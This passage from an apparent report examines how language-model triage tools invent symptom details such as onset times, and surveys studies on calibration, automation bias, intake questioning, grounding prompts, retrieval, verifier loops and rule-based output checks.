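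A small gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy doesn't make the confidence score useful for a single patient. A system that was right in 80% of cases and stated 80% confidence every time would have no gap, but its score would be the same for right and wrong answers. The score also applies to the triage level, not to each detail in the model's account of the symptoms. A model could justifiably report high confidence that crushing chest pain needs an ambulance and still invent the time the pain began.

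### Agreement and repeatability

A developer might instead ask the model to review its own answer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested how well such reviews agree with the original answers. They asked each of ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. They adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance agreement and 1 meant perfect agreement.

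The researchers then compared these scores with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes from a physician-validated set. Models that agreed with themselves more also tended to repeat more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for performance on medical exam questions. They estimated that the odds of repeating a mistake would be about three times as high at perfect agreement as at chance-level agreement, and that a 0.2 increase in the score would raise the odds by about 25%.

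This doesn't prove that consistency causes mistakes. The study was observational and included only ten models, and within a single model the score didn't predict which concepts would cause trouble. Mancoridis and Hitzig also couldn't fully separate consistency from a general tendency to answer "yes", though that tendency would also make self-review unreliable. The test that contributed most to the result measured whether a model would approve an answer with incomplete reasoning. The researchers compare this to triage advice that is broadly right but omits when to seek urgent care.

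Agreement between different models is weak evidence too, because they often make the same mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies that found highly correlated errors among leading models. In the first round of Farag's cough test, all eight models wrongly blamed enalapril, so a vote among them would not have caught the error.

Getting the same answer repeatedly from one model is no better. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini Japanese symptom vignettes paired with invented patients and had it choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. Six scenarios contained red flags, and for most of these the only acceptable actions were going to the emergency department or calling an ambulance.

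The model under-triaged between 99.7% and 100% of the red-flag cases under every condition. When Harada minimized the randomness of the model's output, the average share of runs that gave the most common answer rose from 0.44 to 0.91 with one prompt and from 0.46 to 0.93 with another, but the under-triage rate stayed at 100%. For a sudden, severe headache that worsened with movement, the most common answer was self-care.

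A reviewer could miss the problem for two reasons. Many of the red-flag answers told the patient to act immediately, which sounds urgent even when the action is to rest at home. In 1,920 answers to milder cases, the model never recommended an action outside the broad acceptable range, so a test without red-flag cases would have made it look safe.

The near-100% rate is weak evidence about today's triage tools because Harada tested one small, older model and set the acceptable actions from the literature, without having clinicians judge the cases. The prompts also told the model to behave as a layperson and avoid treatment advice, so it may have imitated what people do instead of recommending what they should do. Still, testing one model is enough to show that an answer can be both highly repeatable and unsafe.

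### Do people catch wrong advice?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias is older than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

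A randomized trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a smaller effect with ChatGPT-4o. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult the model's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians who got unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations had deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The score appears to average all six cases, so the difference on those three was probably larger.

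Fluent explanations can make patients more likely to accept an AI's errors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy dropped by 21.1 points if a language model explained the answer, compared with 14.6 points if they saw only the prediction and a confidence score. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the explanation and 8.6 points without it.

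The AI in this experiment was right ten times out of twelve, so explanations helped on average. If the gains and losses stayed the same, AI advice with an explanation would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

The 153 primary care physicians in the study were much less affected by wrong advice, perhaps partly because their task was harder. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, which left little room for a decline. But *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the same research, reports that medical students deferred more to wrong advice on the same task, so experience probably helps. Physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

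Citations can also make physicians more likely to accept a wrong AI answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI answer with its sources. In 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already believed the AI may have judged its sources more generously. A triage summary that puts a patient's words beside an invented onset time for a symptom might have a similar effect.

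Overall, the physicians in that study improved from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the system corrected far more errors than it caused. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA in clinical practice. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught an invented symptom.

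Most of the errors planted in the experiments on wrong advice were ones a physician could check against medical knowledge or an image. A nurse can't use knowledge of how strokes develop to tell whether a patient's hand went numb two days ago or two hours ago. Experienced physicians' resilience to wrong advice may therefore not extend to invented onset times, which a reviewer can check only by asking the patient.

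## Asking for missing details before deciding

A missing onset time is easiest to ask about at intake, while the patient is still typing and before anyone has assigned a triage level. Like a nurse, a patient-facing tool then has to work out which missing facts could change the urgency and ask about those.

### What people leave out

The randomized study that Ranji discusses shows how incomplete a first message can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

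The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The participants had the whole scenario in front of them. Real patients also have to notice which sensations matter, though they have a stronger reason to be thorough. Several participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one held back information to test the model's suggestions.

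Missing details explain only part of the poor results. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Better questions could help the models name relevant conditions more often, but could not make participants use them, and many participants left out a relevant condition they had already seen. The drop was smaller for triage, where the models chose the right level 56.3% of the time on their own. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as people without a model.

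The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. When Bean and colleagues reran the experiment with a language model playing each participant, the triage score rose to 57.3%. Most other experiments on intake use simulated patients, so they may make the task look easier than it is.

### The eight items of OLDCARTS

Clinicians often organize their questions about a symptom with the mnemonic OLDCARTS. Here it is applied to the man with the numb hand.

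| Item | Question | About time? |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | When did it start, and was it sudden or gradual? | Yes |
| Location | Which part of the hand is numb? | No |
| Duration | How long has it lasted, or how long was each episode? | Yes |
| Character | Is it tingling, burning or a complete loss of feeling? | No |
| Aggravating and alleviating factors | What makes it worse or better? | Sometimes, as in "worse at night" |
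| Radiation | Does it spread up the arm? | No |
| Timing | Is it constant, or does it come and go? | Yes |
| Severity | Can you still hold a cup? | No |

None of the items explicitly covers whether the symptom is getting worse or has stopped. A clinician may ask about both under timing, but a program should have a separate field for each.

OLDCARTS also describes one symptom at a time, so it doesn't cover other symptoms, such as a drooping face, or existing illnesses and medicines. A tool could therefore collect all eight items about a patient's vomiting and miss that the patient has diabetes and has stopped taking insulin.

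### Turning "a while ago" into dates

Different kinds of vague time phrases need different questions. For a phrase like "a while ago", the question should usually refer to an event the patient can date. For example, a woman wrote on Tuesday, March 10, 2026 that her arm went numb a while ago and is fine now. The service requires same-day assessment if the episode was in the past week.

The tool first asks whether she has any weakness, facial drooping or trouble speaking now, and she says no. It then asks, "Was it in the past week, longer ago, or are you not sure?" She isn't sure. When the tool asks whether she remembers anything else from around that time, she says it happened just after her grandson's party. The tool asks for the party's date, and she answers, "The 5th."

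The program can now store March 5 as the earliest date and March 10 as the latest. The exact day is still unknown, but no further question is needed because every date in the range falls within the past week. If the party had been on February 27, the range would include dates on both sides of the one-week limit, and another question would be worthwhile.

The wording of the questions also matters. A leading question such as "It was more than a week ago, wasn't it?" encourages the user to agree, while including "not sure" among the choices lets the user answer without guessing.

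### When to stop and send the patient to emergency care

The tool should stop asking questions as soon as an answer puts the patient at the emergency level and no later answer could safely lower it. If the man says his hand went numb within seconds and is still clumsy, the tool should tell him to call an ambulance without asking whether the numbness spreads. Hospital staff will want to know exactly when the symptoms began, because some stroke treatments are suitable only within hours of onset, but the ambulance crew can ask him.

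The Emergency Severity Index works similarly. Its first two decision points identify patients who need immediate treatment or are at high risk, and a nurse can usually settle them from the main complaint and the first vital signs. A full history comes later, for patients who can wait.

Models sometimes need to ask questions before deciding, even when the complaint is frightening. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, describe a 25-year-old with stabbing left-sided chest pain that worsens with each breath. They recommend immediate emergency care if the pain is severe or rapidly worsening, or if the patient has trouble breathing, faints or coughs up blood. Otherwise, same-day assessment can be appropriate while the cause is uncertain. They consider it poor judgment to send this patient to the emergency department before asking about any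 of those signs.

### Telling a model to ask first

Hua and colleagues tested whether a short instruction makes models ask questions before giving advice. They wrote four cases with vague openings, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and ran each on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice without the instruction, and none did with it.

The instruction was less effective at getting models to ask the right question. In one case, a person with diabetes was vomiting and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In a version where a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. When the script later made the patient mention the skipped insulin, every model recognized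 the danger, so the models had the medical knowledge but didn't ask for the fact they needed to apply it.

The instruction did not fail in every case. In the sore-leg case, the long car ride that raised the risk of a blood clot came up in all six conversations, with or without the instruction. The sample is tiny because each case ran once per model and condition. None of the four cases was harmless, so the test can't show whether the instruction also leads models to send too many people to hospital.

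Some models rarely ask for missing details. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on reports of hospital safety incidents. The models had to decide whether Minnesota's rules required the hospital to report each incident. In 1,362 cases, the researchers withheld a fact needed for the decision, and the model could either ask for it or give a verdict immediately.

| Model | Incomplete cases in which it asked nothing |
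|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 99.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 99.9% |

A larger version of HuatuoGPT, a medical model like MedGemma, was almost as bad, at 98.8%. Han and colleagues suggest that medical training may reward confident single replies, but they didn't test that explanation. Llama's low figure is misleading because its replies often included questions, but seldom about the missing fact.

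Incident reports differ from symptoms, so a model that asks about Minnesota's rules might not ask a patient about insulin. The results are still a good reason to test whether a model asks questions before it is used for intake.

### A program that blocks the diagnosis

A developer can also design the system so that the model doesn't decide when to stop asking questions. Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built such a system using OLDCARTS in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*. They call it neuro-symbolic because it combines a neural network (here, a language model) with explicit programmed rules.

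One copy of the model acts as a triage nurse. It asks one question at a time and labels each with the OLDCARTS item it concerns. A program reads the label and marks that item as collected. When the nurse model signals that it is ready for a diagnosis, the program counts the marks. If there are fewer than eight, it blocks the handoff and sends the model a list of the missing items.

Five more copies then suggest diagnoses independently, and the program measures how much they disagree. Another copy writes the final report. A safety supervisor, also a language model, approves the report or returns it with objections. After three rejections, the system gives no diagnosis. The supervisor receives the disagreement score, but its instructions are to reject a report only for clinical safety reasons, not for uncertainty alone.

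The researchers tested the system with Llama 3.1 70B and 150 simulated patients based on medical exam questions.

| Setup | Average items collected, out of 8 | Diagnoses scored as correct |
|---|---|---|
| No completeness check, one diagnostic run | 2.4 | 38.0% |
| Completeness check, one diagnostic run | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Completeness check, five diagnostic runs | 6.7 | 49.3% |

The check clearly made the model ask more. The average stayed below eight because the interview ended after 15 turns even if items were missing.

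There is no sign that the fuller histories improved the diagnoses. With one run, accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points, or eight patients, which could be chance. Accuracy rose to 49.3% with five runs, but a case then counted as correct if any diagnosis from any run matched the answer. Srivastava and colleagues didn't try five runs without the completeness check, so the extra guesses may explain the whole gain.

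The check also has a basic flaw in that the program marks an item as collected when the model asks the question, before the patient replies. If the woman with the numb arm answered "no idea" when asked about onset, the program would still mark onset as collected. A safer version would wait for the reply and store either a usable value or "patient doesn't know". In the second case, it would let the interview continue but flag the onset as missing for the rule that sets the urgency.

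The disagreement score has a similar problem. It is an entropy that is 0 when all the suggested diagnoses have the same meaning and 1 when they are spread evenly over several meanings. But each run can list several diagnoses. If all five runs listed the same three, the score would be 1 even though the runs agreed perfectly. The average score in the test was 0.93, well above the warning threshold of 0.5. An average that high means at least 85% of cases must have exceeded the threshold, so the warning could hardly separate doubtful cases from clear ones.

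The researchers left the safety supervisor out of these tests, so its value is unknown. They also scored diagnoses, not triage levels.

### Do models use the answers?

A complete history helps only if the model changes its assessment when the answers call for it. The September 2026 study *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tested whether models do this, using 425 nurse-patient conversations simulated by language models and 50 written by clinicians. Six models assigned an Emergency Severity Index level at five points in each conversation, starting after four turns, when the patient had stated the main complaint, and finishing at the end of the conversation.

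The study measures agreement with the reference labels by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones. As before, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between assigned and reference levels ÷ average squared gap under random pairing of the same levels)

Confusing level 1 with level 2 gives a squared gap of 1, while confusing level 1 with level 5 gives 16. If both sets of levels are spread evenly from 1 to 5, random pairing gives an average squared gap of 4. Someone who was one level off in a quarter of the cases and correct in the rest would score 1 − 0.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.94. QWK treats errors in both directions alike, so it can't show whether a system under-triages.

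The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given a completed hospital record. On the simulated conversations, the best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.473 after the opening complaint and 0.457 at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.392 to 0.346. No model improved more than trivially, and two Qwen models became clearly worse. Scores were higher on the clinician-written conversations, but the extra turns made no clear difference there either.

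The researchers conclude that the opening complaint determines the prediction. Consistent with this, deleting turns from the first half of the remaining conversation changed almost nothing. Deleting the complaint lowered agreement by as much as 0.21 at the first point, but by only 0.01 to 0.09 at the end of the conversation, perhaps because a model can infer the complaint from later turns. The safer conclusion is that the models got little from the later answers beyond what was already in the complaint.

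The models could find relevant facts in those answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified more red flags in the most urgent cases than in the least urgent ones. Yet in four open models, the typical probability given to the correct level fell by at least half between the first and last points. On the clinician-written conversations, it fell in three of the four.

In another test, the models and three clinicians could assign a triage level at any of the five points or wait for more information. On 50 of the simulated conversations, most models decided fairly early, while the clinicians tended to wait. The best model reached a QWK of 0.295, compared with 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 for the clinicians.

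The gap is large, but the comparison has weaknesses. The three clinicians became co-authors of the study, although they didn't see the reference labels or the models' answers. The conversations were generated from cases with a known level, which may have made them clearer than real ones. The clinicians could also have made frequent small errors, because with evenly spread levels, being one level off in 45% of cases can still give a QWK of 0.887.

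The main runs had extended reasoning switched off, so a current triage tool might do better, but switching it on mostly lowered scores on the simulated conversations. Having the models plan first or vote over five answers didn't reliably help either.

*BayesBench* provides some evidence that taking part in the conversation can itself make urgency estimates worse. Seven open models either read a patient's symptoms one by one or discussed them with a simulated patient who reported them accurately. Five of the seven gave the correct urgency level a final probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower after the discussion than after reading. The two largest showed no clear difference. The simulated patient reworded the symptoms, which may have blurred some details. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest models in use now.

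A developer can check whether the tool uses the answers it gets by changing one decisive answer near the end of a finished conversation. If the triage level for the man's numb hand stays the same when "it built up over days" becomes "it happened all at once", asking more questions won't make the tool safer.

### The cost of another question

Long questionnaires delay care, and some patients give up. In a hypothetical service where 5% of the remaining users leave at each question, about 857 of 1,000 people would finish three questions and 663 would finish eight. A real service should measure its own rate, separately for people with urgent symptoms if it can. Hua and colleagues worry that pain or fatigue could stop a patient from reading a long reply to the end. If so, the sickest users might be among the first to abandon a questionnaire.

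*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to keep the list short. For each diagnosis, it defines a set of at most 12 facts that a consultation should normally establish, and it penalizes a model for collecting information outside that set. The benchmark is built from 35,792 real online consultations, which averaged 13.1 messages from doctor and patient together. Asking about all eight OLDCARTS items one at a time would take 16 messages before any advice.

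A triage service can ask fewer questions than a diagnostic one, because it needs only the facts that could change the level of care. Whether the man's hand tingles or burns may help a doctor find the cause, but it matters less to the urgency than whether the numbness came on suddenly. Asking several questions in one message would save time, though patients may answer only one.

The order of the questions matters most when someone leaves early. If the tool asks about sudden onset first and the man says yes, it can tell him to call an ambulance in its next message. If it starts with location and character and he leaves after two questions, it won't have the information to warn him that he may be having a stroke.

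## Prompts, retrieval and second-model checks

A model can still add details when it writes the summary, even after a thorough intake interview. To prevent or catch these additions, developers can change the model's instructions, give it medical reference text, or have a second model check its output.

### Telling the model to use only what the patient wrote

A grounding prompt instructs a model to report only what the patient's message states and to support each finding with an exact quotation. For the man with the numb hand, the model can support "numb right hand" with "My right hand went numb". It has nothing to quote for "no drooping of the face", so it should omit that finding.

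A preregistered experiment on patient messages tested how much such an instruction helps. Most models read 450 messages under each prompt, decided whether each message contained a safety hazard, and listed their findings with quotations. A second prompt added an instruction to identify only findings that the message explicitly stated. A third kept this instruction and also told the model to list symptoms, medicines and medical history before judging the danger.

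| Model | Prompt | Unsupported findings | Hazards detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Basic | 8.2% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction | 6.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction and steps | 3.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction | 7.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction and steps | 1.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Basic | 8.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Instruction | 9.3% | 79.0% |
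| Qwen3-32B | Instruction and steps | 4.9% | 85.7% |

The instruction alone made little difference to unsupported findings, and the small changes could be due to chance. Adding the steps helped much more. The basic prompt already asked for exact quotations, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of quoting itself.

But the instruction also lowered Qwen3-8B's hazard detection rate from 85.7% to 57.3%, perhaps because recognizing a hazard often takes some inference. A developer who tests a grounding prompt should therefore count missed emergencies as well as invented symptoms.

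On a separate set of real-world messages, 12.7% to 17.2% of findings were unsupported with the basic prompt, and 4.4% to 9.9% with the instruction and steps. These ranges include a fourth model, DeepSeek-R1 70B.

The experiment provides little evidence about invented times because it counted a finding as unsupported only if both the quotation and the name of the symptom were missing from the message. "Numbness, gradual onset" would pass if the model quoted "went numb", even if the onset was invented. To extend the method to timing, a prompt has to ask for a separate quotation for the onset, and the developer has to check that that quotation refers to time.

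In another part of the experiment, models wrote their own code to search the message, and between 50.0% and 96.9% of their findings were unsupported. The software kept the message in a variable outside the prompt, so some models may have answered without reading it. The researchers attribute the unsupported findings to the code environment, but their comparison also changed the instructions. When Llama was given a prescribed search procedure in both settings, its rate of unsupported findings was lower with code (7.7%) than without it (23.2%).

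Quoting does not protect against false medical details already in the patient's message. Omar and colleagues tested a cautionary prompt aimed at this problem, but it only partly solved it.

### Reasoning before the answer

A model that states its answer first tends to write a justification that fits it, even when the answer is wrong. *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024) describes a test of this using yes/no questions that need several reasoning steps. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% correctly, although it could recognize 87.03% of its incorrect claims as incorrect. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced the errors. The test used models from 2022 and 2023, and many newer ones reason before answering by default.

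Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons they tested. This figure measures how often the method helped, not how many hallucinations it removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

*Med-HEAL* (2026), which used questions about hospital discharge summaries, reports mixed results, with modest gains for models that already reasoned well. Prompt changes can also help one model and harm another, so developers have to retest a prompt after switching models. In the study by Marimuthu and colleagues, the structured prompt that lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's accuracy raised Mistral 7B's by 15.4 points.

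Reasoning can help with timing when the message contains the necessary facts. For the man with the packing job, writing out the dates of the numbness and the job may help the model identify that the job started too late to have caused the numbness. But some models in the cough test wrote a timeline and still attributed the cough to the drug. If the man doesn't say when the numbness began, more reasoning can only produce a more elaborate guess.

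### Fetching guidelines and similar cases

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the language model's prompt before the model answers. The program often finds these passages with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Retrieval lets a developer update the medical information without further training. In tests by Shen and colleagues, further training made one small model worse.

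Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built a retrieval-based triage system for a Hong Kong emergency department. The model first summarizes the nurse's triage note, selects up to two relevant sections of the local triage guidelines, and predicts which specialty will treat the patient. A program then filters a database of 3,000 past visits for patients of a similar age in that specialty, and finds the closest matches by comparing embeddings.

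The model makes one provisional recommendation from its own risk assessment, one from the guidelines and one from the past cases. It reconciles these into a single triage level from 1 to 5 and explains which evidence mattered most. Wong and Wong compared this system with its underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, without retrieval. Senior nurses who didn't know the original triage levels set the reference labels for 236 visits.

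| Result | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level correct | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Over-triaged | 68 of 236 | 30 of 236 |
| Under-triaged | 4 of 236 | 3 of 236 |

The last two rows count only moves between three broad bands (levels 1 and 2, level 3, and levels 4 and 5). Retrieval more than halved over-triage, but under-triage was too rare to show whether retrieval reduced it. The system's weighted kappa against the reference labels was 0.902, about the same as the 0.887 between nurses.

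These are strong results for one hospital. The past cases came from the same department as the test cases, so the system could learn local habits that wouldn't apply elsewhere. The notes also included vital signs and a nurse's observations, which a consumer chatbot wouldn't have.

The telephone-triage system ALLMTS uses guidelines more directly, since its model answers the guideline's questions. On 50 curated scenarios, Janiszewski and colleagues found it 98% accurate, compared with 94.4% for a panel of five nurses. It over-triaged at most 2% of cases, while models asked directly for a triage level over-triaged up to 50%. One case equals two percentage points, so the difference in accuracy from the nurses means little, but the reduction in over-triage is too large to dismiss for that reason.

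Retrieved text doesn't always help. *Med-HEAL* also tested adding similar worked examples to the prompt. With one version of this method, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 48.4% for the medical model BioMistral and from 88.7% to 86.9% for Qwen2.5.

### What retrieval can't find

A guideline can correct a model's false claim that a stroke never affects just one hand. It can also show that the speed of onset matters, which can prompt the tool to ask about it. But neither a guideline nor another patient's record contains the time this man's hand went numb.

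Retrieving similar cases could even make the model more likely to invent details. If the closest match begins "sudden numbness, two hours ago", the model might copy that onset into the man's summary. Wong and Wong scored triage levels, so their results don't show whether this happened. A developer can reduce the risk by extracting the patient's facts before the model sees any retrieved cases.

Retrieval also takes time. Wong and Wong's full process took about a minute per case, which is acceptable for a second opinion but long for someone describing a stroke. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant that runs a quick emergency check before it retrieves anything. In a test built from 150 patient profiles, the system caught 86.7% of the emergencies, and 89.7% of its alarms were correct. Those figures include emergencies that it recognized only while generating the reply, so the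 quick check alone may catch fewer.

### A verifier for symptom timelines

In the cough test, Grok did better when one of its agents checked the timeline before the group answered. *CRAFT* makes a similar check compulsory. One model, the generator, gets a report about a vaccine reaction and a list of the symptoms in it. It sorts the symptoms into stages, from earliest to latest. A verifier, also a language model, then gives the timeline up to five points, one for each condition it meets:

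- The format is valid and the stages run from earliest to latest.
- Symptoms that the report doesn't mention are in a separate group at the end.
- Every symptom appears exactly once.
- Symptoms in the same stage occurred around the same time.
- The order follows the report's time cues.

A timeline with at least three points passes. Otherwise the generator receives the verifier's comments and produces another draft, for up to four rounds. In one published example, the generator put shingles and memory loss in the same stage, the verifier flagged this, and the second draft correctly separated them.

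The researchers tested the method on 3,166 reports and counted a timeline as correct only if every stage matched the reference.

| Model | No verifier | First draft in the loop | After up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3% | 26.9% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.7% | 27.5% | 28.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 14.4% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 36.6% | 37.1% |

Only GPT-4.1 improved much from the verifier's feedback. Llama and MedGemma made nearly all their gains on the first draft, before the verifier had commented, so those gains more likely came from a fixed program that repairs the format of each draft. Claude did slightly worse with the verifier than without it, because the feedback loop made it revise timelines that were already nearly right.

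The loop can go badly wrong with a stricter verifier, which *CRAFT* uses for comparison. In one example, a parent reported that their son had chest pain and was very tired on Saturday, June 19. On Monday he went to the hospital with severe chest pain, and doctors found heart inflammation and high troponin, a sign of heart damage. Claude correctly placed Saturday's symptoms before the hospital findings. The verifier rejected this order and returned an instruction to merge the two stages. After Claude merged them, the verifier returned an instruction to split them again.

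The third draft was correct, but the verifier rejected it for the same reason as the first. The fourth draft was wrong, but the loop had reached its limit and returned it. Claude had produced the right timeline twice, and with a limit of three rounds the loop would have returned it by luck. If the verifier has never accepted a draft, a triage system shouldn't treat the last one as settled. It should keep every draft and send the case to a person.

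The test also covers only reports that contain evidence of an order. It doesn't show whether the loop would invent an order when the text gives none, which is the situation that matters most for the man's message.

### Checking each finding against the note

In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) check one finding at a time. Their system searches clinical notes for six warning signs of bowel cancer, such as rectal bleeding, and for a family history of the disease. A model labels each finding "yes" or "no" and quotes its evidence. A second step turns each answer into a separate claim. This step has no access to the note, so it can't introduce new evidence.

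A verifier then checks each "yes" by comparing the quotation with the note, using exact matching and several similarity measures. A model judge also reads the whole note to decide whether the quotation supports that finding, in this patient and at the right time. For a "no", the verifier searches the note for evidence that the first model missed. Claims that fail go to a refiner, which proposes a correction and sends it back for another check. Any claim still unresolved after five rounds goes to a person.

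Hooman and colleagues tested this on 4,033 labels from 578 notes. The share of "yes" answers that were correct rose from 76.4% to 84.9%, while the share of true findings detected stayed at about 70%. All the language-model steps used Llama 3.1 8B. Ministral 3 14B, a larger model from another family, gave similar results in the checking loop.

Only eight of the 367 claims that the verifier sent for correction had quotations with no basis in the note, while 222 failed the check on clinical meaning. In one case, the model answered "yes" to abdominal pain and quoted a real passage about bright red blood, which supported a different finding. A triage model could make the same mistake by quoting "the other day" as evidence of gradual onset, and a program that only checks that the quotation appears in the text would approve it.

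The loop corrected 98 wrong labels but made 35 correct ones wrong. Most of the benefit was in the labels for rectal pain, rectal bleeding and abdominal pain. For diarrhea, constipation and weight loss together, it corrected seven labels and introduced 15 errors. A developer should therefore check the results for each symptom before using such a loop on all of them.

Only 61 claims (1.5%) went to a person for review. The published rates imply about 297 wrong final labels, roughly 209 of them missed findings. Even if all 61 reviewed claims were wrong, at least 236 errors would have passed without review. A single clinician set the reference labels, and the study didn't test whether the system could extract an onset or a duration.

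### Choosing a method

| Method | Added time | Errors it can reduce | What it leaves uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding prompt with quotations | Very little | Unsupported symptoms, and times if each needs its own quotation | Real quotations that don't support the finding |
| Step-by-step reasoning | A longer answer | Unsupported symptoms and wrong order | Guesses that come with plausible reasons |
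| Retrieval | About a minute in Wong and Wong's system | Medical falsehoods and misapplied triage rules | Any onset the patient didn't give |
| Timeline verifier | About three rounds on average for GPT-4.1 | Wrong order of listed symptoms | Symptoms missing from the list, and good drafts it rejects |
| Claim-by-claim check | A check for each finding, plus corrections | Unsupported findings | Most of the findings the first model missed |

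Quotations and a few reasoning steps are a sensible starting point for a patient-facing tool because they add little delay. The tool could then use claim-by-claim checks only for facts that can change the triage level, such as whether numbness began suddenly. Retrieval is most useful when the model has to apply a guideline. If the onset is missing, none of these methods replaces asking the patient about it.

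A second model is useful only if it catches errors that the first one makes:

Errors that remain = errors by the first model × share of those errors that the checker misses

If a model invents an onset in 10% of summaries, a checker that misses a fifth of these errors leaves them in 2% of summaries. But the two models may have learned the same typical pattern, for example that a numb hand comes from a compressed nerve and starts gradually. If the checker therefore misses four-fifths of the invented onsets, errors remain in 8% of summaries. A test on randomly planted errors could miss this problem, because the checker may be good at catching mistakes that neither model would naturally make.

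Checking answers with a different company's model may help, but models from different companies can make the same mistake, as they did in the cough test that HLTH describes. GPT-4 can recognize many of its own false claims, which suggests that a model can usefully check even its own answers if asked a separate, specific question.

Before it receives the summary, the checker should therefore read the man's original message and answer "What does he say about how the numbness began?" The right answer is "nothing". If the checker also writes "gradual", the two models agree, and a person or program will catch the mistake only by comparing their answer with his message.

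## Checking the output against fixed rules

In rule-based verification, a developer writes fixed conditions that a program can use to compare a model's output with the patient's message, without using another model. The program gives the same result every time it applies the conditions to the same output. The rules in this section test what the model wrote. The completeness check that Srivastava and colleagues used at intake was also a fixed rule, but it only counted the questions the model had asked.

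### The checks in order

Free text is hard to test, so the model returns a structured record that pairs each finding with a quotation from the message. The program then checks the record against fixed rules.

```
record = the model's findings, each with a quotation, and its triage level

for each finding:
    if the message does not contain the quotation: mark it unconfirmed
    if the finding is negative and the quotation is not, or the reverse:
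        mark it unconfirmed
    if it has a number or unit that the quotation lacks: mark it unconfirmed

for each symptom and each suspected cause:
    convert the patient's time words into an earliest and a latest start
    if the model's start time is outside that range: replace it with the range

for each suspected cause:
    if its earliest start is later than the symptom's latest start: reject it

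for each red-flag rule:
    if confirmed findings match it: raise the level to the rule's minimum
        (never lower the level)
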